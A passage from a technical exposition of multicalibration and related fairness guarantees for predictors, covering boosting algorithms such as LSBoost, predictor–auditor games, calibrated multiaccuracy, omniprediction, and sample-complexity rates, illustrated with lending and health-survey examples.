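To see why this works in general, consider the people whose prediction changes from v under the old model to u under the new one. For each of them, the squared distance to p* falls by

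(v − p*)² − (u − p*)² = (v − u)(v + u − 2p*).

If the new predictor is perfectly calibrated on the old level set, p* averages u among these people, so their squared error falls by (v − u)² on average. The average squared error therefore falls by exactly the average squared change in the predictions. In the four-cell example, both are 0.04.

With a tolerance of α and bins of width λ, the result becomes

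old squared error − new squared error ≥ average squared change − (4α + λ).

Any large change must therefore be an improvement. With λ = α, and after allowing for level sets too small to test, the squared error can rise by at most 6α. If C includes the level sets of several existing models, the same argument shows that the new predictor is nearly as accurate as the best of them.

The guarantee is only useful for small tolerances. With α = 0.005, the squared error can rise by at most 0.03. With α = 0.05, the limit is 0.3, which is more than the largest squared error possible when predicting 1/2 for everyone (0.25). The theorem covers only squared error, so it does not rule out an increase in classification errors.

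### Regression within each level set

A single regression can correct many subgroups at once. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, use this to build an algorithm called LSBoost. It rounds all predictions to multiples of 1/m and works as follows:

1. In each level set, fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, using only the cases in that level set.
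2. Replace each prediction with the output of the regression for its level set, rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/m.
3. Repeat until a round lowers the squared error by less than a chosen amount, then keep the predictor from before that round.

In the four-cell example, a regression on group membership makes all the corrections in one round. Among people with a prediction of 0.2, it predicts 0.4 for A and 0 for B. Among those with a prediction of 0.8, it predicts 0.6 for A and 1 for B.

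To see why LSBoost produces a multicalibrated predictor, suppose that E[h(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v] = a > 0 for some function h and prediction v. As with boosting in the previous section, adding the best multiple of h to the prediction lowers the squared error, here by a²/E[h(x)² | p(x) = v] within the level set. So if no regression can lower the squared error in any level set, no such h exists. This argument requires a regression that can rescale its functions and add constants to them, as linear regression and regression trees can.

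Globus-Harris and colleagues measure multicalibration by averaging the squared errors across level sets. For a tolerance of α on this measure and functions whose squares are at most B, LSBoost takes at most 2B/α rounds. A tolerance of α = 0.0001 guarantees an ordinary multicalibration error of at most 0.01. With B = 1, LSBoost then takes at most 20,000 rounds, and the proof uses about 20,000 distinct predictions.

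The paper also shows that multicalibration forces a predictor to be as accurate as p* exactly when the class of regression functions satisfies a weak learning condition. For every set of people on which p* has a lower squared error than the best constant prediction, some function in the class must also beat that constant, though perhaps only slightly. Functions of group membership alone fail this condition in the four-cell example. If everyone starts at 0.5, none of these functions improves on that constant, so LSBoost stops there.

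In one experiment, Globus-Harris and colleagues used LSBoost to predict people's incomes from US census data, with 500,000 cases and ten features. They capped incomes at $100,000 and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. They compared LSBoost with gradient boosting, a standard method that repeatedly fits one model to the residuals of the whole population. With trees that make only one split, LSBoost had lower squared error on test data and much lower calibration error over 100 rounds. With deeper trees, LSBoost overfitted more, and gradient boosting had lower squared error but did not minimize calibration error.

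LSBoost stopped after 20 to 41 rounds, far fewer than the theoretical limit. It also trained a given number of trees faster than gradient boosting, because separate processors can fit the regressions for different level sets. With 50 level sets, LSBoost trained 1,000 trees of depth three in 46 seconds, while gradient boosting took 337 seconds. But the experiment measured calibration over the whole population, so it provides no direct evidence about calibration within subgroups.

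### A game between a predictor and an auditor

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) describes many of these algorithms as a repeated game. In each round, one player chooses a predictor. The other, the auditor, chooses a cell and bets that the predictions there are too high or too low. The auditor's payoff is the error in that direction, weighted by the size of the cell. If the first player chooses p*, the auditor cannot gain anything.

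Each player can use either a best response or a no-regret strategy. A best response is the best reply to the other player's current move. A no-regret strategy uses the results of earlier rounds, and its average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A common example is Hedge, which chooses at random and gives more weight to options that have done well so far. The combination of strategies determines what kind of predictor the game produces.

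| Predictor's strategy | Auditor's strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Best response | A single predictor, taken from one of the rounds |
| No-regret | No-regret | A random mixture of the predictors from all rounds |
| Best response | No-regret | A sequence of forecasts for cases that arrive over time, even if an adversary chooses them |

The cell-by-cell algorithm resembles the first combination. In each round, the auditor finds a cell with a large error, and the algorithm adjusts the predictor to reduce it. This can require a lot of data because the auditor has to search for a violation in every round.

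When both players use no-regret strategies, they usually need less data, but they produce a random mixture of predictors. The mixture can be multicalibrated even if none of its predictors are. Suppose half of a group has a true probability of 0.3 and the other half has 0.7. One predictor gives 0.5 to the first half and 0.7 to the second, while another gives 0.3 to the first half and 0.5 to the second. Each is off by 0.2 for half the group. If the lender tosses a coin to choose between them, someone given 0.5 is equally likely to come from either half, so the outcome rate among people given 0.5 is also 0.5. The mixture is perfectly calibrated on the group, but two identical applicants can receive different predictions.

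This approach also led to better algorithms. For outcomes with k classes, Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the number of searches needed for a single predictor from order k to order log k. With 100 classes, this replaces a factor of 100 with about 5. Another algorithm gives a subgroup with share s a tolerance of ε√s on its size-weighted error, instead of a uniform ε. With ε = 0.01, the uniform tolerance allows any error at all in a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of the population. The new tolerance for that subgroup is 0.001, which limits each prediction bin's error, averaged over the subgroup, to 0.1.

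### One framework for many boosting methods

*Multicalibration Boosting* (May 2026) combines several methods in one algorithm. In each round, an auditor proposes functions h that may depend on a person's features and their current prediction. The algorithm uses separate validation data to choose the h with the largest violation, then subtracts a multiple of that h from the predictor. If h depends only on the features, this is a method for multiaccuracy. If h marks the members of a subgroup within one prediction bin, it is a method for multicalibration. Replacing the residual with a different measure of error extends the algorithm to other tasks, such as predicting a quantile of the outcome.

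The algorithm divides the violation by the root mean square of h, so that the scale of h doesn't affect the result, and stops when the scaled violation is small enough. For a cell with share β and gap g, the scaled violation is βg/√β = g√β. Requiring this to be at most α gives the cell a size-weighted tolerance of α√β, the same square-root rule as in the game-based algorithm. The paper proves that a predictor that passes this test is multicalibrated.

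It also shows that if the algorithm keeps running with squared error, its predictions approach the closest predictor to p* that it can reach by adding combinations of the auditor's functions to the initial model. For other losses, a related measure called a Bregman divergence replaces squared distance. The final predictor is multicalibrated on every combination of the functions available during the run, a class that may be much richer than the original C.

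The speed of convergence depends on the loss. For smooth losses in general, the paper proves only a sublinear rate, so each further improvement can take many more rounds than the last. If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to stay large while the loss is far from its minimum, the excess loss falls by at least a constant fraction every round. If that fraction is 10 percent, the excess loss falls to a tenth of its initial value within 22 rounds.

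The experiments used simulated data with five continuous features and two yes-or-no features representing gender and ethnicity. A linear model had larger subgroup errors when fitted without the two group features. Other experiments found a trade-off between calibration and overall loss, which early stopping helped control. This is consistent with the accuracy theorem of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, because the theorem concerns predictors calibrated on the population, whereas a long run on limited data can start to fit noise.

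### A different subgroup for each prediction

Many of these algorithms search each level set separately, so they satisfy the stronger requirement introduced earlier as strict multicalibration. *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, by Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), calls it swap multicalibration. It differs from the standard definition in the order of the maximum and the average:

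standard: max over c of E_v |E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v]| ≤ α

swap: E_v [max over c of |E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v]|] ≤ α

Here E_v is an average over the predictions v, weighted by how many people receive each one. The standard definition averages each subgroup c's errors over all predictions and then takes the worst subgroup, while the swap definition takes the worst subgroup separately for each prediction and then averages.

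The standard error and the swap error can differ greatly. In the earlier example with 100 rows of people, where each subgroup contained the positive cases in one row, the standard error is 0.0025. The swap error, which counts the subgroup in every row, is about 0.167.

The cell-by-cell algorithm meets the stronger requirement because it stops only when every sufficiently large cell has a small gap, whether or not the cells in different bins belong to the same subgroup. Gopalan and colleagues note that the original algorithm provides this guarantee without changes. LSBoost has the same advantage because it fits a separate regression in each level set.

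A predictor that meets only the standard definition can be made to meet the swap definition by rounding its predictions. In the example, merging every ten neighbouring rows and giving them their average prediction reduces the swap error to about 0.02. Each bin then contains ten of the subgroups, but only the worst one counts towards the error. Gopalan and colleagues prove that rounding a predictor with a standard error of α into bins of width δ gives a swap error of at most 2√(α/δ) + δ. This guarantee can be considerably weaker than the original one. With α = 0.000001 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.03, so it is better to use an algorithm that searches each level set from the start.

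## What can you conclude from each guarantee, and from calibrated multiaccuracy between them?

Multiaccuracy is enough for estimating averages, even in a population with a different mix of people, but it is much less useful for predicting individual outcomes. Calibrated multiaccuracy adds calibration over the whole population, though not within each subgroup. This addition removes much of that weakness and supports several conclusions that researchers first drew from multicalibration.

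### Averages in a new population

By definition, multiaccuracy gives the right average for every subgroup in C, up to the tolerance. It can also give the right average for a population that supplied no outcome data. Suppose a health agency fits a model of disease risk to a survey in which 80 percent of people are under 65. It then wants to estimate how common the disease is in a town where only 40 percent are. Assume that the town differs from the survey only in its age mix, and that people with the same features have the same risk in both places. To match the town, each younger person in the survey has to count 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times and each older person 0.6/0.2 = 3 times. If w(x) is this weight, then

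town's average outcome − town's average prediction = E[w(x)(y − p(x))],

where the expectation is over the survey population. The right-hand side is the multiaccuracy error for the test function w. If the size-weighted error is at most 0.005 in each age group, the estimate for the town is off by at most 0.5 × 0.005 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.0175. The agency needs to know the features of the town's residents, but not their outcomes.

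The usual method for this problem is propensity scoring, which estimates the probability σ(x) that a person with features x comes from the survey rather than the town, and weights the survey outcomes in proportion to (1 − σ(x))/σ(x). Each town needs new weights. With multiaccuracy, the agency can fit one predictor before it chooses a town, provided that C contains the weights for every town it might study. *Multi-CATE* (2024) credits this idea to a 2022 paper by Kim, Kern and colleagues, who called it universal adaptability, and applies it to estimates of how much a treatment helps different people. *HappyMap* (2023) builds a suitable class by including the ratio (1 − σ(x))/σ(x) for every σ in a chosen family. *Multicalibration Boosting* cites two studies in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as propensity scoring, and often better, both overall and within subgroups.

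The estimate can be wrong if the town also has more smokers and no test in C involves smoking. Large weights magnify errors, so a group that is ten times as common in the town contributes ten times its original error. If people with the same features have different risks in the two places, no reweighting of the survey will help.

A predictor can lose calibration in a new population even if its average prediction stays correct. The earlier four-cell predictor was multiaccurate on groups A and B and calibrated overall. In a town where everyone belongs to A, its average prediction is still right, but 40 percent of people with a prediction of 0.2 have positive outcomes. Multicalibration on a class that contains w prevents this because it tests the residual against products w(x)h(p(x)), which measures calibration in the new population. For a similar reason, *HappyMap* uses tests that depend on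 both the features and the prediction when the goal is a small squared error in the new population.

### Guessing individual outcomes

Suppose a lender has to guess whether each applicant will repay. A rule c(x) gives +1 for "repays", −1 for "defaults", or a value in between. Its correlation with the outcomes is E[c(x)(2y − 1)], where 2y − 1 is +1 for a repaid loan and −1 for a default. A rule that always gives +1 or −1 and has a correlation of α guesses correctly for a fraction (1 + α)/2 of applicants, so a correlation of 0.5 means 75 percent of its guesses are right.

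In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta and colleagues ask how well the lender can guess from the predictions alone if the best rule in C has a correlation of α. The lender can guess at random, choosing "repays" with probability p(x), which produces the simulated outcomes described earlier. Suppose the best rule always gives +1 or −1. It then disagrees with the real outcomes for a share (1 − α)/2 of applicants. Under multiaccuracy it has the same correlation with the simulated outcomes, so it disagrees with those equally often. The real and simulated outcomes can therefore differ for at most a share 1 − α of applicants, so the random guesses have a correlation of at least 2α − 1 with the real outcomes.

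If the best rule is right for 90 percent of applicants, the random guesses are right for at least 80 percent. But if the best rule is right for 75 percent, the bound is only 50 percent, which a coin toss would achieve.

The paper's introduction states this bound for a lender that guesses "repays" whenever the prediction is above 1/2, but the proof covers only random guesses, and the bound can fail with a threshold. Suppose C contains only constant rules. A third of applicants are certain to repay but have predictions just below 1/2. The rest have predictions of 1, and 75 percent of them repay. The average prediction and the repayment rate are both about 83 percent, so the predictor is multiaccurate. The best constant rule guesses that everyone will repay and is right 83 percent of the time, so α is 2/3. Random guesses are right for 67 percent of applicants, which exactly meets the bound.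 The threshold is right for only 50 percent, because it is wrong about all of the first group and a quarter of the second.

When α is 1/2, a multiaccurate predictor can be useless for guessing. This happens in the earlier example with jobs, savings and guarantors, where the predictor uses the guarantor the wrong way round. Guessing from the job alone is right for 75 percent of applicants, but no rule based on the prediction can beat a coin toss.

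Casacuberta and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with almost any class C. Their construction uses a pseudorandom function g, which a computer can evaluate quickly but whose values, +1 and −1, look like independent coin tosses to every test in C. Such functions exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. Let f be a rule in C that gives +1 for half of all applicants and −1 for the rest, and define

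p*(x) = (2 + f(x) + g(x))/4 and p(x) = (2 + f(x) − g(x))/4.

Each row of the table below covers about a quarter of applicants.

| f(x) | g(x) | True probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The difference between p* and p is g/2, which has almost no correlation with any test in C, so p is multiaccurate. The rule f is right for 75 percent of applicants. But at each of the three predictions, about half of the applicants repay, so the predictions carry no information about the outcomes.

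### What overall calibration adds

These examples all fail calibration over the whole population. If the predictor is also calibrated, thresholding it at 1/2 gives guesses with a correlation of at least α. When the tolerance is zero, the proof takes two steps.

1. Take the people with a prediction of v. By calibration, a share v of them have positive outcomes. If v is above 1/2, the lender guesses "repays", which has a correlation of 2v − 1 with their outcomes. If v is below 1/2, the lender guesses "defaults", and the correlation is 1 − 2v. Over the whole population, the correlation is therefore E|2p(x) − 1|.
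2. By multiaccuracy, the best rule c satisfies α = E[c(x)(2y − 1)] = E[c(x)(2p(x) − 1)]. Since c(x) is between −1 and 1, this is at most E|2p(x) − 1|.

Both properties are needed. Calibration makes the guesses as reliable as the predictions indicate, but a calibrated predictor may predict 1/2 for everyone. Multiaccuracy rules that out whenever C contains an informative rule. With a tolerance of τ for both properties, the correlation is at least α − 4τ. If τ is 0.01, the share of applicants guessed correctly is at most two percentage points below the best rule's.

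### Alternating between averages and calibration

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* introduced calibrated multiaccuracy in 2022, together with an algorithm that achieves it:

1. Correct subgroup averages, as in Section 4's methods, until the predictor is multiaccurate on C.
2. Round the predictions to a fine grid and estimate the ECE.
3. If the estimate is above 3α/4, where α is now the tolerance, replace each prediction with the outcome rate of its level set and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

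One pass may not be enough, because recalibration can make the subgroup averages wrong again. Suppose group A has 200 members, all with a true rate of 0.5, but the predictor gives 0.6 to half of them and 0.4 to the other half. Group B has 100 members, all with a true rate and a prediction of 0.6. The average prediction equals the true rate in both groups. But only 110 of the 200 people with a prediction of 0.6 have positive outcomes, as do 50 of the 100 people with a prediction of 0.4.

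| Step | A, first half (true rate 0.5) | A, second half (0.5) | B (0.6) | Average squared distance to p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0067 |
| Recalibrate | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0017 |
| Correct subgroup averages | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.6 | 0.0004 |
| Recalibrate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

After the first recalibration, the predictor is calibrated overall, but its average prediction is 0.525 in A, where the true rate is 0.5, and 0.55 in B, where the true rate is 0.6. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) also finds a tension between calibration and multiaccuracy, and uses it to prove a lower bound on how hard they are to achieve together.

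The alternation still ends, because both kinds of correction bring the predictor closer to p*. Recalibrating a level set from v to its outcome rate u lowers the average squared distance there by (u − v)². The average reduction over all level sets is at least the square of the ECE, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. In the example, the first recalibration lowers the average squared distance by 0.005, which is more than 0.0044, the square of the initial ECE of 0.067.

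After allowing for rounding and estimation errors, each recalibration lowers the distance by at least α²/8. If the algorithm starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone, the distance is at most 1/4, so it recalibrates at most 2/α² times, or 800 times for α = 0.05. The bound on calls to the weak agnostic learner grows at the same rate as for multiaccuracy alone. Lu and colleagues proved in November 2026 that calibrated multiaccuracy needs less data than multicalibration.

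In the example with jobs, savings and guarantors, recalibration gives everyone a prediction of 1/2. This removes the false information about guarantors, but also everything the predictor had learned about jobs and savings. The next subgroup corrections restore the information about jobs and savings, so applicants with both get 1, those with neither get 0, and those with exactly one stay at 1/2. The predictor is now calibrated and multiaccurate, and guesses based on it are right for 75 percent of applicants, the same as for the best rule in C.

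*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives an example where a common shortcut, fitting one regression and then adjusting its output with a single increasing curve, cannot work. There are two yes-or-no features, and the four combinations are equally common. The true probability is 1 for people with only the first feature, 1/2 for people with only the second, and 0 for people with both or neither. C contains the groups that each feature defines.

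Multiaccuracy allows the predictions t, 1 − t, 1/2 − t and t, in the same order, for any t between 0 and 1/2. Calibration leaves only t = 0, which gives the true probabilities. But an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features cannot produce these probabilities, because having the first feature raises the true probability for people without the second and lowers it for people with the second.

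The alternating algorithm solves this example in one round. It starts from 1/2 and corrects the group averages, which gives predictions of 3/8, 5/8, 1/8 and 3/8. Recalibration then replaces 1/8 with 1/2, 3/8 with 0 and 5/8 with 1. Recalibration succeeds because it replaces the prediction on each level set with that set's outcome rate, even if that changes the order of the predictions.

### One predictor for many decisions

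An omnipredictor lets a lender use the same predictions after its profits or costs change. Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from taking action t when the outcome is y. For each loss function, the user treats p(x) as the true probability and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The predictor p is an omnipredictor for a set of loss functions and a class C if, for every loss in the set, these actions have an average loss no higher than that of the best c in C, up to a tolerance. The best c may differ between losses.

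The proof again uses simulated outcomes. If the outcomes really came from p, treating p(x) as the true probability would be optimal. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* extends this to real outcomes by comparing losses under both:

- The user's action depends only on the prediction, so calibration makes its average loss the same for real and simulated outcomes.
- For an action c(x), the difference between the two average losses is E[∂ℓ(c(x))(y − p(x))], where ∂ℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t). Multiaccuracy on the function ∂ℓ(c(x)) makes this difference small.

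The required tests therefore depend on the loss. For squared error, (y − t)², the function ∂ℓ(t) is 1 − 2t, so multiaccuracy on c and on constants is enough. Other losses may require a richer class, as the table shows.

| Loss functions | Tests for multiaccuracy, in addition to overall calibration |
|---|---|
| Losses used in linear regression, logistic regression and other generalized linear models | C itself |
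| Any bounded loss, if every test in C has only the values 0 and 1 | C itself |
| Powers of the error, such as (y − t)⁴ | Powers of the functions in C, here up to c³ |
| Losses that change gradually with the action, even if they are not convex | Indicators that c(x) lies in a narrow interval |
| Any bounded loss, for any C | Every bounded function of c(x) |

The second row covers most classification problems, including those where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Its conclusion holds because any function of a yes-or-no value is a constant plus a multiple of that value. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) proves that calibration and multiaccuracy on the appropriate tests also give omniprediction when there are more than two classes.

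Multicalibration on C covers all convex losses with a bounded slope without adding any tests to C. This is its main advantage when C contains functions that take many values and nobody knows in advance which convex loss will matter. Even multicalibration on C can be insufficient for losses that are not convex.

A small experiment in the same paper compared three approaches on artificial data with two features. The first fitted a separate linear model to each loss, the second used a single least-squares regression for all losses, and the third alternated between linear regression and recalibration. The table shows the average loss for each approach.

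| Loss | Linear model fitted to this loss | Least squares for every loss | Calibrated multiaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Absolute | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Logarithmic | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.635 |

The calibrated predictor did much better than least squares on the logarithmic loss but slightly worse on the exponential loss. With ten features, it beat the separately fitted models on three of the four losses. The data came from well-separated clusters, which a single linear model cannot represent, so the comparison favours the more flexible method.

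Omniprediction from calibrated multiaccuracy compares losses over the whole population, so the predictor can still serve a subgroup badly. In the four-cell example, with the earlier payoffs of 7 units for a repaid loan and −3 for a default, the lender earns 1,000 units in total using the predictions, compared with 800 from approving all 400 applicants, but still gives up 100 units in group A. Calibration within A would prevent this loss, because the lender's decisions would then be the best available for each prediction within the group. Swap multicalibration gives a stronger guarantee, which holds even when the competing rule and the loss change with the prediction.

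### A use in complexity theory

Complexity theorists use such predictors to find inputs on which a problem is hard. Suppose every program up to a certain size gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question on at least a share δ of inputs. Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma of 1995 shows that there is then a single set of inputs on which all somewhat smaller programs do barely better than guessing. In general, this set can contain at most a share 2δ of inputs, because random guessing on a set of that size already produces errors on a share δ of all inputs. A multiaccurate predictor of the right answers guarantees a set of size δ, with each input weighted by the predictor's error. Casacuberta and colleagues reach the full 2δ by giving more weight to inputs with predictions near 1/2. Their proof needs calibration overall and a version of multiaccuracy with the same weights. Researchers had already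 obtained 2δ from multicalibration, which also finds hard inputs within each part of a partition of the inputs but takes much more computation.

### A graded scale

Low-degree multicalibration, Gopalan and colleagues' series of requirements based on polynomials of the prediction p, also gives some of the benefits of multicalibration. Degree k uses powers up to p^(k−1), so degree 1 is multiaccuracy and degree 2 adds the test that limits overconfidence within subgroups.

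With zero tolerance, degree 2 also ensures that, within each subgroup, the average prediction is at least as high for positive cases as for negative ones, because the covariance between prediction and outcome equals the variance of the predictions. If μ is the subgroup's outcome rate, the average prediction among its positive cases is μ + Var(p)/μ. For a rate of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, the average prediction is 0.5 for positive cases and 0.33 for negative cases. The true probabilities would show at least as large a gap, since their variance is at least as large. Multiaccuracy alone allows the average prediction to be lower for positive cases than for negative ones.

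Degree 2 also guarantees a low squared error. If C contains the constant 1, the residual is orthogonal to both c and p, so for every c in C

E[(c(x) − p*(x))²] = E[(p(x) − p*(x))²] + E[(c(x) − p(x))²].

The predictor's mean squared error against p* is therefore at most that of any function c in C, and the difference in error is exactly the average squared difference between the predictor and c.

The same condition also gives a better guarantee for the random guesses from the classification problem. Their correlation with the outcomes is E[(2p(x) − 1)(2p*(x) − 1)], which at degree 2 equals E[(2p(x) − 1)²]. This is at least the square of E|2p(x) − 1|, which is at least α by multiaccuracy. The correlation is then at least α², compared with 2α − 1 under multiaccuracy alone. The table converts these bounds into the share of guesses that are right.

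| Best rule in C | Multiaccuracy, random guesses | Degree 2, random guesses | Calibrated multiaccuracy, threshold of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 85% | 70% | 74.5% | 85% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 95% |

Degree 2 and calibrated multiaccuracy rule out different errors. The four-cell predictor satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy but fails degree 2, because its predictions are too extreme within group A. But a predictor can satisfy degree 2 and still be miscalibrated within a subgroup. Suppose a subgroup has three equally common predictions, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with true rates of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The average residuals are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. They sum to zero, and so do their products with the predictions, so degree 2 holds. A lender that approved everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5 would include the third of the subgroup with a prediction of 0.5, whose true rate is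 only 0.3.

Degree 3 detects this error, because multiplying the residuals by the squared predictions gives a total of 0.018 instead of zero. A predictor with m distinct predictions is multicalibrated if it passes degree m with zero tolerance, because a polynomial of degree m − 1 can pick out any one of the m values. Passing degree k also ensures that the average of p^k in a subgroup is at most the average of p*^k. Low degrees need less data than full multicalibration, especially when there are many outcome classes.

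### Learning from many multiaccurate predictors

The negative results about guessing concern a single multiaccurate predictor. Suppose instead that a learner has an algorithm that can produce a multiaccurate predictor for any set of outcomes. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learner can call this algorithm repeatedly to find guesses almost as good as those of the best rule in C.

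A version of their main example shows why one call is not enough. Suppose each case consists of 101 coin tosses, the outcome is the last toss, and the tests in C can use only the total number of heads. A predictor that copies the first toss is perfectly multiaccurate, because the first and last tosses have the same relationship to the total, but it is right only half the time. The best rule in C predicts whichever side came up more often and is right about 54 percent of the time.

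Copying other tosses and averaging the results brings the predictions closer to 1/2, which improves calibration. But no average of the first 100 tosses gives any information about the last one. To make the algorithm return something new, the learner requires each new predictor to be multiaccurate within every level set of the average so far.

Once the average gives the first 100 tosses equal weight, everyone in a level set has the same number of heads among those tosses, so the total number of heads determines the last toss. A predictor that ignores the last toss fails the test, so the algorithm has to return one that uses it.

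To get multiaccuracy within one level set, the learner keeps the real outcomes in that set and replaces all others with outcomes simulated from the previous predictor. The distribution of features doesn't change, so the same algorithm applies. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ calls, each with a tolerance on the order of ε², to come within ε of the best rule's accuracy.

The same approach can produce an omnipredictor or a multicalibrated predictor, but then the learner chooses at random among the averages from different rounds. Since earlier algorithms built multiaccurate predictors from agnostic learners, an efficient method for either multiaccuracy or agnostic learning now gives an efficient method for the other. Learning to match averages for every possible set of outcomes is therefore about as hard as learning to guess the outcomes, even though a single predictor with the right averages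 may not help guess them.

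## How much more data and computation does calibration per subgroup need?

For a tolerance of ε, multicalibration can need up to about 1/ε times as many labelled cases as multiaccuracy, and calibrated multiaccuracy falls in between. The gap narrows as the number of subgroups grows, but widens very quickly when there are more than two possible outcomes.

### The first bounds

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that about log|C|/(α²γ) labelled cases are enough for multiaccuracy, where |C| is the number of subgroups, α is the error allowed within each one and γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population. Their bound for multicalibration is log|C|/(α^{11/2}γ^{3/2}). With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, and ignoring constants and the log|C| factor, multiaccuracy needs 20,000 cases under these bounds and multicalibration about 5 billion.

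Later algorithms needed less data, but their guarantees used different measures of error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, from April 2026, converts all the guarantees to the ECE of the worst subgroup, weighted by size. On this measure, the original algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ cases, LSBoost 1/ε¹⁰ and the game-based method of Haghtalab and colleagues 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.05, that is about 1.3 billion, 10 trillion and 160,000 cases. These figures are upper bounds for the worst case, so an algorithm with a high bound may still do well on real data.

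### The rates settled in 2026

Researchers have since found how many cases the best possible algorithm needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The table gives these rates for errors averaged over the whole population, with calibration measured by the ECE. The last column leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the terms that depend on |C|.

| Requirement | Labelled cases needed | For ε = 0.05 |
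|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | log\|C\|/ε² | 400 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random predictions allowed | log\|C\|/ε² + 1/ε^{5/2} | about 1,800 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, one fixed prediction per person | log\|C\|/ε² + (log\|C\|)^{1/3}/ε^{8/3} | about 2,900 |
| Multicalibration | log\|C\|/ε² + 1/ε³ | 8,000 |

The omitted terms can narrow the gap between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. For the 77,520 subgroups defined by four of 20 yes-or-no features, log|C| is about 11.3. Multiaccuracy then needs about 4,500 cases and multicalibration 12,500, less than three times as many. With 100 features, there are almost 63 million such subgroups, log|C| is about 18, and the ratio falls to about two. Once log|C| reaches 1/ε, all four rates are the same up to constants and logarithms.

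For an error of at most 0.05 in a subgroup with 2 percent of the population, ε has to be 0.001, as before, so 1/ε² is a million and 1/ε³ is a billion. These figures can be too high, because the rates in the table also cover test functions that are nonzero for everyone. A small subgroup adds less noise to a population average, which is why the 2017 bound for multiaccuracy is only 20,000 cases in this example.

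The exponent also depends on how error is measured. If the measure averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones, the rate for multicalibration becomes 1/ε^{3/2}. But a gap of 0.05 is 0.0025 when squared, and with ε = 0.0025 the new rate again gives 8,000 cases.

### Where 1/ε³ comes from

Calibration over the whole population needs only about 1/ε² cases, because a lender can estimate the average outcome and predict it for everyone. A fixed number of subgroups doesn't change this rate. Since k subgroups divide the population into at most 2^k cells, the lender can predict the average outcome in each cell using about 2^k/ε² cases. With ε = 0.05, this method needs 3,200 cases for three subgroups but 12,800 for five, which is more than the general rate of 8,000.

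For larger classes, the lender can limit its predictions to K evenly spaced values. Rounding to these values adds an error of about 1/K, and noise in the outcomes of n cases adds about √(K/n). With 20 values and 8,000 cases, each error is about 0.05.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that no algorithm can do much better, even one that randomizes its predictions. Suppose there are 20 equally common types of applicant, ordered from lowest to highest true probability. The lender knows that each type's true probability is one of two values about 0.05 apart, but not which one.

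Among people with the same prediction v, the true probabilities increase from type to type, so v is too high for every type below some cut-off and too low for every type above it. If C can separate the types at any cut-off, these overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel. A multicalibrated predictor must therefore be close to the true probability for most types, which reveals which of the two values is correct. Telling apart two probabilities that differ by 0.05 takes about 1/0.05² = 400 cases per type, so 20 types need about 8,000.

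The proof approximates all the cut-offs by combining a much smaller number of subgroups, so C does not need a separate subgroup for every cut-off. This number grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Multiaccuracy avoids the higher requirement because its tests cannot use a different cut-off for each prediction.

### What random rounding saves

Until November 2026, no one had shown that calibrated multiaccuracy needs less data than multicalibration. A year earlier, *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* had reached a rate of about 1/ε³ with an algorithm that must loop over every function in C. Lu and colleagues lowered the rate to 1/ε^{5/2} by using random rounding that leaves the average prediction unchanged.

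The algorithm first learns a multiaccurate score for each person, then randomly rounds it to one of the two nearest values on a grid. A score of 0.34 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 with probability 0.6. Its average is still 0.34, so the rounding doesn't affect multiaccuracy. Always rounding to the nearest value would shift each score by up to half the grid spacing, and a test in C might detect these shifts.

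Random rounding also does little harm to calibration. Some people who receive a prediction of 0.4 had scores between 0.3 and 0.4, and others had scores between 0.4 and 0.5. If scores are evenly spread, the two sets are equally large and have average scores of 0.367 and 0.433, so together they average 0.4. Errors remain only at the two ends of the grid. When scores are unevenly spread, the algorithm uses narrower intervals where scores are more common, so the errors still nearly cancel.

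With m intervals, rounding then adds an error of about 1/m² instead of 1/m. The algorithm also has to make the scores match the outcomes on average among the people who receive each grid value, which adds an error of about √(m/n). Both errors are about ε = 0.05 with about 4.5 intervals and 1,800 cases, instead of 20 values and 8,000 cases.

The cancellation may fail within a subgroup. For example, if most of its members have scores just below 0.4, too few will have higher scores to offset them. So this method gives calibration over the whole population but not within each subgroup.

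### One fixed prediction for each person

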